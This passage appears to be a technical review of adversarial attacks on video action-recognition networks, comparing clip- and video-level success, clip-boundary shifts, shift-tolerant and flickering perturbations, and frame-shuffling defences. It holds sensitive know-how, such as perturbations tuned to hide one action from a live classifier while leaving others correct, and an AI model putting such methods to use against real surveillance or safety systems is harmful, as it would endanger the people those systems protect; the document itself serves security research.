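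Successful iterative attacks altered between two and three of the 11 frames on average. With refreshing, the average fell from 2.94 frames at the smallest budget to 2.07 at the largest. Without refreshing, it mostly rose, from 2.19 at a budget of 0.01 to 2.75 at 0.035. Inkawhich and colleagues think that a larger budget lets the unrefreshed attack succeed on harder stacks, which require altering more frames. The refreshed attack already succeeds on nearly every stack, so a larger budget mainly reduces the number of frames it alters.

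Averaged over the budgets, altering one frame was enough in nearly 60% of the successes without refreshing and over 40% with it. Both attacks alter the first frame in the same way, so the same stacks succeed after one frame, and the percentages differ only because the refreshed attack has more successes in total. All of these counts exclude failed attempts, in which the attacker alters all 11 frames and the label stays correct.

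### From one stack to a whole video

To test whole videos, Inkawhich and colleagues split each video into non-overlapping stacks, about seven for a video of average length, and averaged the stacks' probabilities. The one-shot attack alters every frame of every stack. The iterative attacks work through the stacks in time order. After each stack, the attacker computes the video label and stops if it is wrong, so later stacks may remain unaltered.

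The one-shot attack therefore gives the cleanest comparison, because it makes the same changes to a stack in both tests and only the averaging is new. With the iterative attacks, the procedure changes as well. The attacker now checks the video label several times, and the attack counts as a success if the label is wrong at any check.

One example from the paper shows how the choice of attack can affect the number of stacks an attacker has to alter. The classifier labels the original stack as rowing with 99.79% confidence. At a budget of 0.025, the three attacks have these results:

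| Attack | Frames altered | New label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 11 | Breaststroke | 97.88% |
| Iterative-saliency | 3 | Breaststroke | 93.12% |
| Iterative-saliency-RG | 2 | Front crawl | 49.58% |

Suppose a video had seven stacks identical to this one. After a one-shot or iterative-saliency attack, four altered stacks would outweigh the three clean ones. After the refreshed attack, front crawl leads by less than 0.50 in each altered stack, while rowing leads by almost 1.0 in each clean one, so the attacker would have to alter five, six or seven stacks, depending on rowing's remaining probability. That makes 10 to 14 altered frames, compared with 12 for the attack without refreshing, so altering fewer frames per stack may not reduce the total for the whole video.

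### Accuracy at both levels

Without an attack, the classifier labels 74.01% of stacks and 80.96% of videos correctly. The next table gives the percentages that it still labels correctly after each attack:

| Budget | One-shot, stacks | One-shot, videos | Iterative, stacks | Iterative, videos | Refreshed, stacks | Refreshed, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 25.74 | 29.44 | 25.25 | 28.88 | 3.80 | 3.91 |
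| 0.01 | 24.79 | 28.51 | 23.66 | 26.90 | 1.45 | 1.02 |
| 0.015 | 23.63 | 28.20 | 22.08 | 25.53 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 19.97 | 23.68 | 17.94 | 20.69 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0.025 | 17.83 | 21.27 | 15.79 | 18.79 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.03 | 15.36 | 18.55 | 13.31 | 16.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.035 | 12.90 | 15.48 | 11.08 | 13.21 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

An appendix to the paper lists stack accuracies for the refreshed attack that appear to be the main results written as fractions and truncated to two decimals. For example, at a budget of 0.005, the appendix lists 0.03 and the main results give 3.80%.

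Stacks and videos start from different accuracies, so the raw numbers don't show how often each attack succeeds. An approximate success rate is

$$\text{success} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

which gives these percentages:

| Budget | One-shot, stacks | One-shot, videos | Iterative, stacks | Iterative, videos | Refreshed, stacks | Refreshed, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
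| 0.005 | 65.2 | 63.6 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| 0.015 | 68.1 | 65.2 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| 0.025 | 75.9 | 73.7 | 78.7 | 76.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| 0.035 | 82.6 | 80.9 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The conversion assumes that an attack never turns a wrong label into a correct one. One-shot could do this because it also alters misclassified stacks, and the true success rate would then be higher than the estimate. If it corrected the labels of 1% of all test videos, the video success rate would be 1.2 points higher, and most of the gap at the smallest budget would disappear.

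The benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, who report accuracy and success rates separately, offers some support for the conversion. TAdaFormer's accuracy falls from 79.96% to 40.38% under attack, which the formula converts to a success rate of 49.5%, the same as the reported rate. But the two rates would also match if the benchmark attacked only the videos that the model had classified correctly.

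The one-shot attack's success rate is 1.6 to 2.9 points lower on videos than on stacks. Averaging seems to protect the classifier slightly, though the sampling error is about ±1.7 points for a rate of 63.6% among about 3,060 correctly classified videos. The rate is lower on videos at all seven budgets, but these results are not independent because they all use the same test videos.

Under the refreshed attack, the true class rarely kept the highest average score because the fooled stacks disagreed on a wrong class. The attack fools 99.9% of stacks, and at a budget of 0.035, only 0.03% of videos kept their correct label, which is about one video in the test set. The attacked stacks of a video must usually have agreed well enough for some wrong class to win. The rowing example suggests a reason for this agreement. All three attacks moved it to a swimming class, and Inkawhich and colleagues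 suggest that water may leave a distinct signature in the optical flow.

The three attacks also rank the same way on stacks and whole videos, with the refreshed attack strongest and the one-shot attack weakest at every budget. The stack results alone would have been enough to choose the best of the three for this classifier.

Iterative-saliency also beats one-shot on whole videos, which is odd. An attack that stops when a stack's label changes should leave smaller margins for the wrong class, and this should weaken its effect on the average. Repeatedly checking the video label may make up for this, or the attacker may have kept altering frames within a stack after its label changed. Inkawhich and colleagues don't specify the stopping rule within a stack when the target is the whole video.

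### Why the two rates came out so close

The paper gives one accuracy for all the stacks and one for all the videos, but it doesn't give the number of fooled stacks in each video. Very different distributions of fooled stacks across videos could produce the same two accuracies.

Suppose 100 videos of seven stacks each are all classified correctly before an attack, and the attack fools 455 of the 700 stacks (65%). If it fools all seven stacks in 65 videos and none in the other 35, it changes 65 video labels. Suppose instead that it fools four stacks in 45 videos and five in the other 55, but 36 of the 100 videos keep their labels because the predictions for their remaining stacks have very high confidence. The attack then changes 64 labels.

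This difference affects what a weaker attack would do. If the stack success rate fell to 43%, the attack would fool an average of three stacks per video. If it still fooled either all of a video's stacks or none, about 43% of videos would change label. If it fooled three stacks in every video, the other four might be enough for nearly all the videos to keep their labels. Using the 2018 result as evidence that stack and video success rates stay close in general assumes something like the first pattern.

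That pattern probably accounts for some of the agreement. If the attack fooled each of seven stacks independently 65% of the time, a majority vote would change about 80% of video labels, well above the 63.6% that one-shot achieved. Successes may therefore cluster in the easier videos. But this classifier averages probabilities, so a few stacks that it still classifies correctly with high confidence could lower the video rate in the same way without any clustering.

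Video length may contribute too. At 12 frames per second, a video shorter than about 1.8 seconds has only one stack, so its stack label and video label are the same. Longer videos contribute more stacks, and if Inkawhich and colleagues counted every stack, those videos influenced the stack rate more than the video rate. They do not report how they sampled stacks to measure stack accuracy or how many stacks each test video had.

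The flow network is another possible cause of the near-equality. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) describes perturbations of at most 0.02 per pixel that make flow networks output almost any flow the attacker wants, such as the flow of a different scene or a flow field showing the number 42. If FlowNet2 is equally easy to manipulate, a small perturbation could corrupt the input to the ResNet in every stack of a video. In that case, a classifier without a flow network might show a larger gap.

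The agreement may also have different causes for One-shot and the refreshed attack. One-shot gets no information from the video label, so the stopping rule cannot explain its result. The refreshed attack fools so many stacks that it would change most video labels whether or not its few failures clustered. The clean and attacked scores of every stack would resolve most of these questions, and the experiment must have produced those scores to average them.

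### Conditions that favoured the attacker

The attacker and the classifier divided each video at the same frames, whereas Li and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know where the clips begin. Knowing the boundaries is a reasonable assumption when the attacker uploads a finished file to a system that always starts at the first frame, but much less reasonable for a live camera.

In the 2018 experiment, the stacks did not overlap, and the classifier used only the centre crop of each frame. The attack therefore did not have to succeed on average across many overlapping stacks and crops, as an attack on the original two-stream network does.

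All the video results use one aggregation rule, the mean of probabilities, although a majority vote would have been easy to compute from the same scores. The results also leave out the appearance stream.

The attacks were untargeted, so they only had to make some wrong class score higher than the true one. In a collection with several swimming and boating classes, there is often a similar action that can do so. A targeted attack would be harder because it would have to push every stack toward the same chosen class, however different that class looked from the true one.

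The paper also doesn't report how many stacks or frames the attacks alter per video, on average, to change its label. Inkawhich and colleagues note that the stopping rule makes the iterative attacks sparser, because it leaves some stacks unaltered. The figure of two to three frames applies to one stack. If the refreshed attack had to alter all seven stacks of a video at its smallest budget, it would change about 21 of the video's 77 frames.

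### Later uses of the attacks

Other researchers have used the frame-saliency attacks since 2018, but none of the available results repeats the comparison between stacks and videos. The closest is in *Scenarios*, a set of reference tests for Armory, a software package that evaluates attacks and defences. The video scenario assumes that the attacker made the video and prepares the attack before distributing it. Its classifier, MARS, takes colour frames but was also trained to imitate a flow network.

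On 100 UCF-101 videos, MARS's accuracy fell from 92% to 0% under either one-shot or iterative-saliency at all three budgets, the smallest of which was 0.004, or about one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Armory gives a single accuracy for each attack, so clip-level and video-level accuracy can't be compared. The result is evidence against FlowNet2 being an unusually weak component, because one-shot left no labels correct in MARS, which computes no flow, but about a quarter correct in the 2018 system at a budget slightly larger than 0.004.

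Armory also reports how often the true class stays among the five highest scores, and here the two attacks differ sharply:

| Budget | Top five after one-shot | Top five after iterative-saliency | Accuracy with compression, one-shot | Accuracy with compression, iterative-saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 26% | 96% | 79% | 81% |
| 0.008 | 22% | 96% | 46% | 47% |
| 0.015 | 20% | 96% | 21% | 23% |

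Both attacks make every label wrong, but the one that stops early nearly always leaves the true class ranked near the top. If the same happens in clips whose scores the system later averages, a few clean clips could restore the correct label.

The last two columns show results for a defence that compresses the video before classifying it. At the smallest budget, compression removes most of the attack's effect. Inkawhich and colleagues do not describe saving the altered frames as a compressed video and classifying them again. Their results at 0.005 may therefore overstate what an attacker could achieve by uploading a video, since uploaded videos are normally compressed.

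ART, a library of attacks and defences, includes a tutorial with an even clearer example of a narrow success. It applies iterative-saliency to a 32-frame clip of a basketball video, using the I3D network and a budget of 8/255. Altering one frame lowers the probability of basketball from 0.725 to 0.425 and raises tennis swing from 0.212 to 0.497. The clip is now misclassified, but tennis swing leads by only 0.072, whereas basketball originally led by 0.513. In a video of similar clips, one clean clip would outweigh six attacked ones. When the attack instead alters all 32 frames in one step, basketball drops out of the top five and discus throwing leads with 0.266.

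Kinfu and Vidal tested the attacks on a 3D ResNeXt-101 network, also with 100 UCF-101 videos. Accuracy fell from 93% to 0% under both the one-shot and iterative-saliency attacks, averaged over three parameter settings. Their best defence, which combines adversarial training with a network that removes perturbations, kept accuracy at 85.1% and 86.3% respectively, but lowered clean accuracy to 79.3%. They too report accuracy at only one level.

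The two tests probably share code or results, so they may not be independent confirmations. Both also include the flickering attack from *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021), which shifts the colour of whole frames. Armory's three accuracies for this attack average 42.3%, exactly the figure Kinfu and Vidal report. Their results for video compression against the frame-saliency attacks are also within half a point of Armory's averages.

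Even with a second set of accuracies, tests in which every label is wrong would show little about aggregation. A more useful repetition would include attacks of moderate strength, as the one-shot results of 2018 do, because some clips would then still be classified correctly and the aggregation rule could affect the video's label.

Plinskiy and colleagues have most of what such a test needs, since their benchmark already computes separate logits for each clip. However, its 14 attacks do not include the frame-saliency attacks, and it records the clean and attacked prediction for each video but no clip-level success rate. Without a defence, the iterated gradient sign attack succeeded on 93.0% of correctly classified Kinetics-400 videos, averaged over the models. An attack can therefore be highly effective on whole videos in modern systems, but that figure does not show how well a clip-level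 result would have predicted this.

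## Testing shifted clip boundaries and changed frame order

In the 2018 experiment by Inkawhich and colleagues, the attacker knew where every clip began. If a classifier starts its clips a few frames later than the attacker expects, each altered frame appears at a different position in its clip, next to frames altered for another clip. *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, by Li, Neupane and colleagues, calls the resulting loss of attack strength the boundary effect. The paper is the 2019 peer-reviewed version of the preprint in which Li and colleagues attacked C3D, which takes 16 frames at a time.

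### How an attack loses alignment

The attacker in this study intercepts a live stream and adds a pattern prepared in advance. The pattern has 16 frames, $p_1$ to $p_{16}$, and repeats for as long as the stream runs. A window that starts where the attacker expects receives the pattern in its original order. A window that starts $o$ frames later receives

$$p_{o+1}, \dots, p_{16}, p_1, \dots, p_o$$

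A shifted clip still contains every frame of the pattern, but each frame is at a different position, and the end of the pattern comes before the beginning. The offset is $o$.

An offset can arise because the attacker doesn't know at which frame the classifier started. It can also arise when the attacker does know, if the stride is shorter than the clip. With a stride of 8, every second window starts halfway through the pattern. In general, a window that moves by $s$ frames meets

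$$\frac{16}{\gcd(16, s)}$$

different offsets, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. This gives all 16 offsets for a stride of 1 and two for a stride of 8. With a stride of 16 there is only one, so the attack is either aligned for the whole stream or out of step by the same amount throughout.

An attacker who edits a finished video has a related problem. Each perturbation stays on the frame the attacker computed it for, but that frame's position changes from clip to clip. At a stride of 1, the frame passes through all 16 positions.

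Classifiers that skip frames can be even more sensitive. Non-local networks build a clip from every other frame of a 64-frame span. If the attacker alters only the 32 frames that the network reads, a shift of one frame makes it read the 32 unaltered frames instead, and the attack has no effect on that clip. The attacker can avoid this by altering all 64 frames, but has to plan for it.

### The same frame at different positions

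To measure how much a frame's position in a clip affects its perturbation, Li and colleagues attacked the UCF-101 test videos with the iterated gradient sign attack from the CleverHans software library. They divided each video into clips in 16 ways, each starting one frame later than the last, and computed new perturbations each time. They then compared the perturbations that a frame received at different positions using a normalized correlation, which is 1 for perturbations that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

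When a frame was at position 5 in one clip and position 9 in another, its two perturbations had an average correlation of 0.39. They are clearly related, since a C3D frame has 37,632 values and two random perturbations of that size would almost always correlate at less than 0.02. But they still differ a lot. If each perturbation moved every value up or down by the full budget, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that they moved about 70% of the values in the same direction and 30% in opposite directions. Other attacks in the library gave very similar results.

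The correlation of 0.39 doesn't show how much of its strength the attack keeps, because the two perturbations may disagree mainly on pixels with small gradients, where the direction of the change matters little. Li and colleagues test this more directly by plotting the success rate against the offset. Success falls as the offset grows, then rises toward an offset of 15, because the pattern repeats every 16 frames and a shift of 15 is one frame away from alignment.

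They connect the effect to C3D being a 3D convolutional network but don't work out the mechanism. Pooling is a more likely cause than convolution. Four of C3D's five pooling layers merge neighbouring time steps in fixed pairs, which reduces 16 steps to one. Moving a frame from position 2 to position 3 puts it in a different pair, and the change carries through the later layers. Convolution alone would cause few problems because it applies the same filter at every time step, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, except near the ends of the clip.

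### Training on every shift

An attacker who doesn't know the offset can look for a pattern that works at every offset. Li and colleagues trained a generator network to produce such a pattern, with no pixel changed by more than 10 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The pattern has to make C3D mislabel one action but still label all others correctly, so that nobody notices the attack. Without this second requirement, C3D correctly labeled only 45.2% of clips of other actions.

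Let $T$ be the training clips of the action to hide, $S$ the clips of all other actions, and $Q_{c(x)}$ the probability that C3D gives to the correct class of clip $x$. $\mathrm{Roll}(p, o)$ is the pattern $p$ shifted cyclically by $o$ frames. The generator minimises

$$\sum_{o=1}^{16}\Big[\lambda \sum_{x \in T} -\log\big(1 - Q_{c(x)}(x + \mathrm{Roll}(p,o))\big) + \sum_{x \in S} -\log Q_{c(x)}(x + \mathrm{Roll}(p,o))\Big]$$

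The first term penalises correct labels for the hidden action, and the second penalises wrong labels for everything else. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. According to the conference slides by Li and colleagues, training applies a random shift each time, which approximates the full sum. They call the result a circular perturbation. The unshifted baseline uses the same two terms.

If the perturbation is a single frame repeated throughout the stream, shifting it changes nothing. The frame is also easy to store, and an attacker could in principle print it on transparent film and stick it to the camera lens.

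Li and colleagues tested the three types on UCF-101 and on Jester, a collection of short videos of 27 hand gestures. The table gives percentages of clips:

| Action to hide | Perturbation | Clips of this action misclassified | Clips of other actions still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply lipstick (UCF-101) | None | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| | Unshifted, aligned | 84.49 | 88.03 |
| | Unshifted, average over offsets | 68.26 | 84.19 |
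| | Circular, average over offsets | 84 | 87.52 |
| | Repeated frame | 87.58 | 83.37 |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | None | 12.9 | 90.4 |
| | Unshifted, average over offsets | 52.42 | 82.36 |
| | Circular, average over offsets | 85.14 | 81.03 |
| | Repeated frame | 84.64 | 80.04 |
| Shaking hand (Jester) | None | 6.3 | 89.9 |
| | Unshifted, average over offsets | 57.78 | Graph only |
| | Circular, average over offsets | 79.03 | Graph only |
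| | Repeated frame | 70.92 | 54.83 |

On UCF-101, an unknown offset lowers the unshifted pattern's success rate by about 16 percentage points and causes more errors on other actions. The circular pattern does slightly worse than the unshifted one when both are aligned but much better on average across offsets. For "sliding hand right", the circular pattern does better by 33 percentage points. In that test, Li and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each pattern so that both would leave similar shares of other gestures correctly classified, which makes the comparison fair.

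These percentages include clips that C3D misclassifies without an attack, so they are not yet clip-level success rates. If those clips stay wrong under attack, the success rates averaged over offsets are:

| Action to hide | Unshifted | Circular |
|---|---|---|
| Apply lipstick | 66.8% | 83.2% |
| Sliding hand right | 45.4% | 82.9% |
| Shaking hand | 54.9% | 77.6% |

When the paper discusses the repeated frame, it swaps the circular pattern's UCF-101 rates from its main results, giving 87.52% for the hidden action and 84.00% for the others. With the rates in the right order, the repeated frame hides the action more often than the circular pattern (87.58% against 84.00%) but leaves fewer other clips correct (83.37% against 87.52%). The repeated frame therefore causes more errors on both the hidden action and the other clips, although Li and colleagues describe the two patterns as "on par".

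The other mistake affects "shaking hand". The discussion gives 57.78% as the share of other gestures that stay correct under the circular pattern, but in the main results that figure is the unshifted pattern's success rate on the hidden gesture, so it can't support the claim that the repeated frame does only slightly worse. With the repeated frame, C3D labels 54.83% of the other gestures correctly, compared with 89.9% without an attack, a drop that an operator would probably notice.

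The repeated frame works least well on "shaking hand" because no other Jester gesture moves in a similar way. "Sliding hand right" closely resembles "sliding two fingers right", so the attacker can change the label without disturbing much of the motion. The circular patterns fit this explanation. Their 16 frames look much alike on UCF-101, where the action can often be recognised from objects and backgrounds, but change more from frame to frame on Jester.

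To make the pattern work when it is shifted, the attacker has to shift it during training. Varying the training clips is not enough. Li and colleagues had already trained the unshifted pattern on clips taken at all possible strides, so the clips began at many different frames of the videos, but the pattern always started at $p_1$.

### What these rates mean for a stream

These rates are all for single clips, and Li and colleagues do not report the smoothed decisions a live classifier would produce from them. They treat a low score in every window as success, and misclassifying 84% of clips falls short of that.

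A UCF-101 video of average length has 180 frames, which gives 165 windows at a stride of 1. If 84% of these are wrong, about 26 are still right. Smoothing could easily hide those 26 if they are scattered through the video, but if they are consecutive, they cover about a second, and the classifier may well report the action.

The outcome also depends on how the system raises an alarm. Suppose a fall detector alerts staff as soon as any window shows a fall. At a stride of 16, the same 180 frames give 11 windows, and the attacker has to fool all of them. If the attack fools each window independently with probability 0.84, it succeeds 15% of the time ($0.84^{11}$), but if it always fools either all the windows or none, it succeeds 84% of the time. The true rate is probably between the two.

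With the unshifted pattern, the stride also matters. In one "apply lipstick" clip that Li and colleagues examined, the unshifted pattern worked only at offsets 0, 1, 2 and 15, whereas the circular pattern worked at all 16. In a longer stream where the clip's content barely changed, a classifier with a stride of 1 would repeatedly get four consecutive windows wrong and the next 12 right. Smoothing over 16 windows would probably restore the correct action. With a stride of 16, the classifier would be wrong throughout if it started in step with the attacker, and right throughout if it started eight frames later.

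An average over offsets describes a long stream reasonably well at a stride of 1, because the windows cover every offset equally often. At a stride of 16, the same average mixes streams where the attack works well with streams where it works badly. Success at each offset, especially the worst one, is more useful in that case.

### Flickering patterns with no fixed start

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2021) uses the same remedy for a different kind of perturbation. The attacker chooses only three numbers per frame, which shift the red, green and blue of the whole frame. The version of I3D in the study takes 90 frames, so a complete pattern has 270 numbers. To make the pattern independent of the starting frame, Pony and colleagues shifted it cyclically by a random number of frames for each video, both at every training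 step and in testing.

The test measured clip-level success, using one 90-frame clip from each Kinetics-400 video that I3D classified correctly before the attack. The universal pattern fooled I3D on 93.0% of these clips when it was aligned with the classifier's input. The version trained on random shifts fooled it on 83.1% at unknown offsets.

The two patterns also differ in visibility. The synchronized pattern changes colour values by an average of 15.5% of the pixel range, and the shift-tolerant one by 18.0%, or about 46 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The shift-tolerant pattern is slightly smoother, changing by an average of 14.0% of the range between successive frames, against 15.7%. Pony and colleagues acknowledge that people can see it. Li and colleagues allowed no more than 10 steps for any pixel, so the similar success rates do not mean the two attacks are equally practical.

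Not knowing the offset lowered the success rate from 93.0% to 83.1%. This drop doesn't show how much the shift training helped, because Pony and colleagues do not report how the synchronized pattern performs at the wrong offset. The closest comparison is a test in which they randomly rearranged the synchronized pattern's values across frames and colours. Success fell to 42.0%, about the same as for a pattern that switched at random between its lowest and highest values (48.0%). So the arrangement matters a great deal, but random rearrangement disrupts it much more than a shift does, because a shift keeps most neighbouring frames together.

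Pony and colleagues also tried the attack on a live camera by sending the pattern to a colour-changing light bulb. The camera recorded 25 frames per second, and I3D classified the last 90 frames twice a second, so each frame contributed to about seven predictions. In a plotted example, I3D ranked "drawing" above the true label, "ironing", while the bulb was flickering, but only after a delay as altered frames replaced clean ones in the 90-frame window. Replacing all 90 takes 3.6 seconds, so a short burst of flickering would leave most of them clean.

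The demonstration is closer to a stream decision than the clip rates are, because it shows many consecutive predictions. But it consists of example videos with no overall success rate, and the system reported each new prediction without smoothing.

### Shuffling the frames as a defence

If perturbations depend on each frame's position, a defender could respond by changing the frame order. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this defense on I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN and X3D in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*. They used 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that all four networks classify correctly, with 32 input frames, or 16 for X3D. The iterated gradient sign attack, with a budget of 4/255 and 30 steps, reduced accuracy to between 0.3% and 8.3%.

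They then divided each attacked clip into chunks and shuffled the frames within each chunk. Accuracy rose above 50% for I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN at every chunk size they tried, from 4 to 32 frames. For I3D and SlowFast, it came close to the accuracy on clean videos shuffled the same way. X3D's accuracy rose much less.

Three further tests help to explain why. The percentages below are accuracies:

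| Network | Ordinary attack | Same perturbation on every frame | One attacked frame repeated | One clean frame repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3 | 17.9 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| SlowFast | 2.3 | 27.5 | 60.4 | 69.4 |
| ir-CSN | 8.3 | 26.6 | 52.9 | 62.3 |
| X3D | 1.8 | 8.3 | 45.9 | 67.4 |

The last column shows that these networks classify most of the videos correctly even when nothing moves, so shuffling reduces their accuracy on clean videos only slightly. But when one attacked frame is repeated to fill the whole clip, its perturbation does relatively little damage, even though it still matches the image. A perturbation computed for frame 10 apparently works mainly at position 10. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found for C3D, although the networks and the test were different.

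Perturbations computed for each frame separately and then combined were nearly as strong as the ordinary attack, reducing accuracy to between 1.0% and 11.8%. The attacker therefore doesn't need to coordinate changes across frames, as long as each perturbation stays on the frame it was computed for.

The defence that Hwang and colleagues built from these findings moves short blocks of frames. To fill the positions starting at $t$, it picks a random starting frame at most $h_1$ frames from $t$, but not $t$ itself, and copies $h_2$ consecutive frames from there. It then moves on by $h_2$ positions and repeats. Some frames can appear twice and others not at all. The classifier combines its results over ten such shuffles. With the best settings for each network, the accuracies were:

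| Network | $h_1$, $h_2$ | Clean videos | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 3, 4 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| SlowFast | 2, 2 | 95.9 | 89.1 | 94.8 |
| ir-CSN | 16, 2 | 88.1 | 70.3 | 74.3 |
| X3D | 16, 1 | 90.8 | 37.6 | 52.2 |

Hwang and colleagues attribute the differences to how well a perturbation works on nearby frames. It works well on nearby frames in ir-CSN and X3D, so the defence has to move frames further, and X3D remains weak even then. They appear to have chosen the settings on the same 1,900 videos they used for testing, which would make the results somewhat optimistic.

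An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. The one in the table, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over many random versions of the defence to find a perturbation that works on most of them. Li and colleagues did much the same when they trained a pattern over 16 shifts. Hwang and colleagues suggest that shuffling resists this approach because there are too many possible orders. I3D's settings allow about 420,000 orders.

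The adaptive attack did less damage than the ordinary one on all four defended networks. Against I3D, it reduced clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. An attacker who knows about the defence can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so a good adaptive attack should never do worse. The adaptive attack was also weaker on the undefended networks, where it left accuracy at 5.5% to 13.2%. These results suggest that the attack was poorly optimised, and they provide little evidence of the most damage an informed attacker could do.

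The large number of possible frame orders may not hinder an attacker much either. With I3D's settings, no frame moves by more than three positions, so the attacker needs only a perturbation that still works after small shifts. Reordering has no effect on a perturbation that is identical on every frame, and such a perturbation reduces the accuracy of undefended networks to between 8.3% and 27.5%. Hwang and colleagues do not report testing it against their defence, although it seems the obvious attack to try.

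Shuffling also works only where frame order matters little for the correct label. In *A Large Scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, Schiappa (2023) found that the models tested were robust to non-adversarial changes in timing on UCF-101, Kinetics-400 and a third dataset, but not on Something-Something v2, which contains everyday actions with objects. Jester would probably be a poor fit for the same reason, since reversing the frames of a hand sliding left makes it look like a hand sliding right.

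### Why a later test found almost no benefit

In the 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, average accuracy under the iterated gradient sign attack was 5.2% without a defence and 5.3% with shuffling. Shuffling helped more against an attack adapted from research on image-quality models, raising accuracy from 9.2% to 24.9%, but this is still far below the results for three of the four networks in the original study.

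The most plausible explanation is that the benchmark's attacker adapted to the defence. Plinskiy and colleagues report adaptive results whenever a defence is differentiable or they can approximate it. Shuffling only reorders frames, so gradients pass through it, and their rule would make this result adaptive. The table does not mark it as adaptive, but other entries also suggest that it is. Blurring normally removes some of a fine perturbation, yet accuracy with blurring was also 5.2%. Median filtering across neighbouring frames gave 3.8%, which is worse than no defence.

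The paper does not specify whether the benchmark used one fixed shuffle for both the adaptive attack and the final classification or drew a new order each time. With a fixed shuffle, the attacker could fit the perturbation to that exact order and the defence would do nothing. The result would be much stronger evidence against shuffling if the order changed each time.

The settings also differ. The benchmark's budget is 8/255, twice that of Hwang and colleagues, but it allows 20 steps rather than 30. A larger budget may keep the perturbation effective even after its frames have moved. Plinskiy and colleagues also do not report the shuffling distances or whether they combined ten shuffles. If they made different choices from the original study, the defence might be weaker, but that can't explain the whole gap, because simple shuffling within chunks already kept three networks above 50% in the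 original study.

The choice of models probably contributes too. The benchmark averages over many classifiers, and shuffling doesn't help some of them. For example, if a temporal segment network averages scores from single-frame snippets, changing their order doesn't change that average, with or without an attack.

The benchmark's summary of results by model covers 19 networks, none of which are among the four in the original study. If the defence average covers the same 19, the benchmark did not retest the original claim on the original networks. If it covers all 30 supported classifiers, the four are included but can't have performed as they did in 2021, when their accuracy under the ordinary attack averaged 72.8% on videos they classified correctly without it. Assuming a typical clean accuracy of about 71%, those results would bring the 30-model average to nearly 7% even if every other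 model scored zero.

The two results are therefore compatible. Shuffling can disrupt a perturbation when the attacker did not expect it, at least in networks that tie each perturbation closely to its position, but there is only weak evidence that it stops an attacker who does expect it. To separate the causes, an experiment would need to run the original four networks at both budgets, with a new random frame order for each classification, and test both the repeated-frame perturbation and one trained on shuffled clips.

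## Testing perturbations that touch only a few frames

Shifting or shuffling moves perturbed frames to positions the attacker did not plan for, but every clip still contains some of them. If the attacker alters only a few frames, some clips may contain none and keep their clean scores. The result for the whole video therefore depends first on how many clips contain altered frames. An attack that alters one frame in 32 can fool nearly every clip that includes an altered frame and still leave the video label correct.

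### How many clips read an altered frame

A classifier that samples videos as Wang and colleagues do uses ten evenly spaced clips, each spanning 64 frames and including every second one. In a ten-second video of 300 frames, the clips start about 26.2 frames apart, so a frame in the middle of the video lies within an average of 64/26.2 ≈ 2.4 spans. Each clip includes half of the frames in its span, so a middle frame appears in an average of about 1.2 clips.

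Individual frames can be far from this average, because clips have to start on whole frames. If the system rounds down, the clips start at frames 0, 26, 52, 78, 104, 131, 157, 183, 209 and 236. Frames 110 and 111 lie in the same three spans, which all start on even frames, so three clips read frame 110 and none read frame 111. No clip reads 113 of the 300 frames, so altering them has no effect on the label.

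For frame 110, the attacked-clip guarantee therefore requires an average margin above 0.43 on the other seven clips. For a frame that appears in only one clip, 0.11 is enough.

An attacker who knows the sampling scheme can choose frames that many clips share. Frames 60 and 187 together appear in six of the ten clips, which is already too many for the guarantee to hold, and five well-chosen frames cover all ten. A perturbation that changes very few frames can therefore affect most or all of the clips. But changing a clip doesn't mean the classifier will misclassify it. Frame 60 is the 31st frame of the first clip, the 18th of the second and the 5th of the third, and the same perturbation has to work at all three positions.

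### Fooling a clip with one frame

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, measured how much the position matters. They took 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos, ten per class, and altered a single frame in clips of 32 frames. The attack was the iterated gradient sign method with 30 steps. At the most vulnerable position in each network, it fooled these percentages of clips:

| Network | Position attacked | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
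|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 31 | 83 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| SlowFast | 29 | 73 | 90 | 96 | 98 |
| ir-CSN | 1 | 60 | 79 | 91 | 97 |

The budgets are measured in steps on the 0-to-255 scale. In I3D and SlowFast, every fourth position is much more vulnerable than the ones between. The vulnerable positions are 3, 7, 11 and so on through 31 in I3D, and 1, 5, 9 and so on through 29 in SlowFast.

In I3D, the cause is how the first layers skip through time. The first convolutional layer combines five consecutive frames and moves forward two frames at a time. A pooling layer then keeps every second result, which reduces 32 frames to eight time steps. The average weights on the five frames are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the fifth frame accounts for almost 60% of the total. If the layer pads the start of the clip with two blank frames, as is usual for a filter of this length, the fifth frames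 in the results that pooling keeps are numbers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31, which are the eight vulnerable positions.

SlowFast has a different weak point, the frames shared by its two pathways. Feichtenhofer and colleagues designed these pathways to receive the same clip at different frame rates. In the version under attack, the fast pathway reads all 32 frames and the slow one reads every fourth. A change to any frame therefore enters the fast pathway, but only changes to the eight shared frames also enter the slow one.

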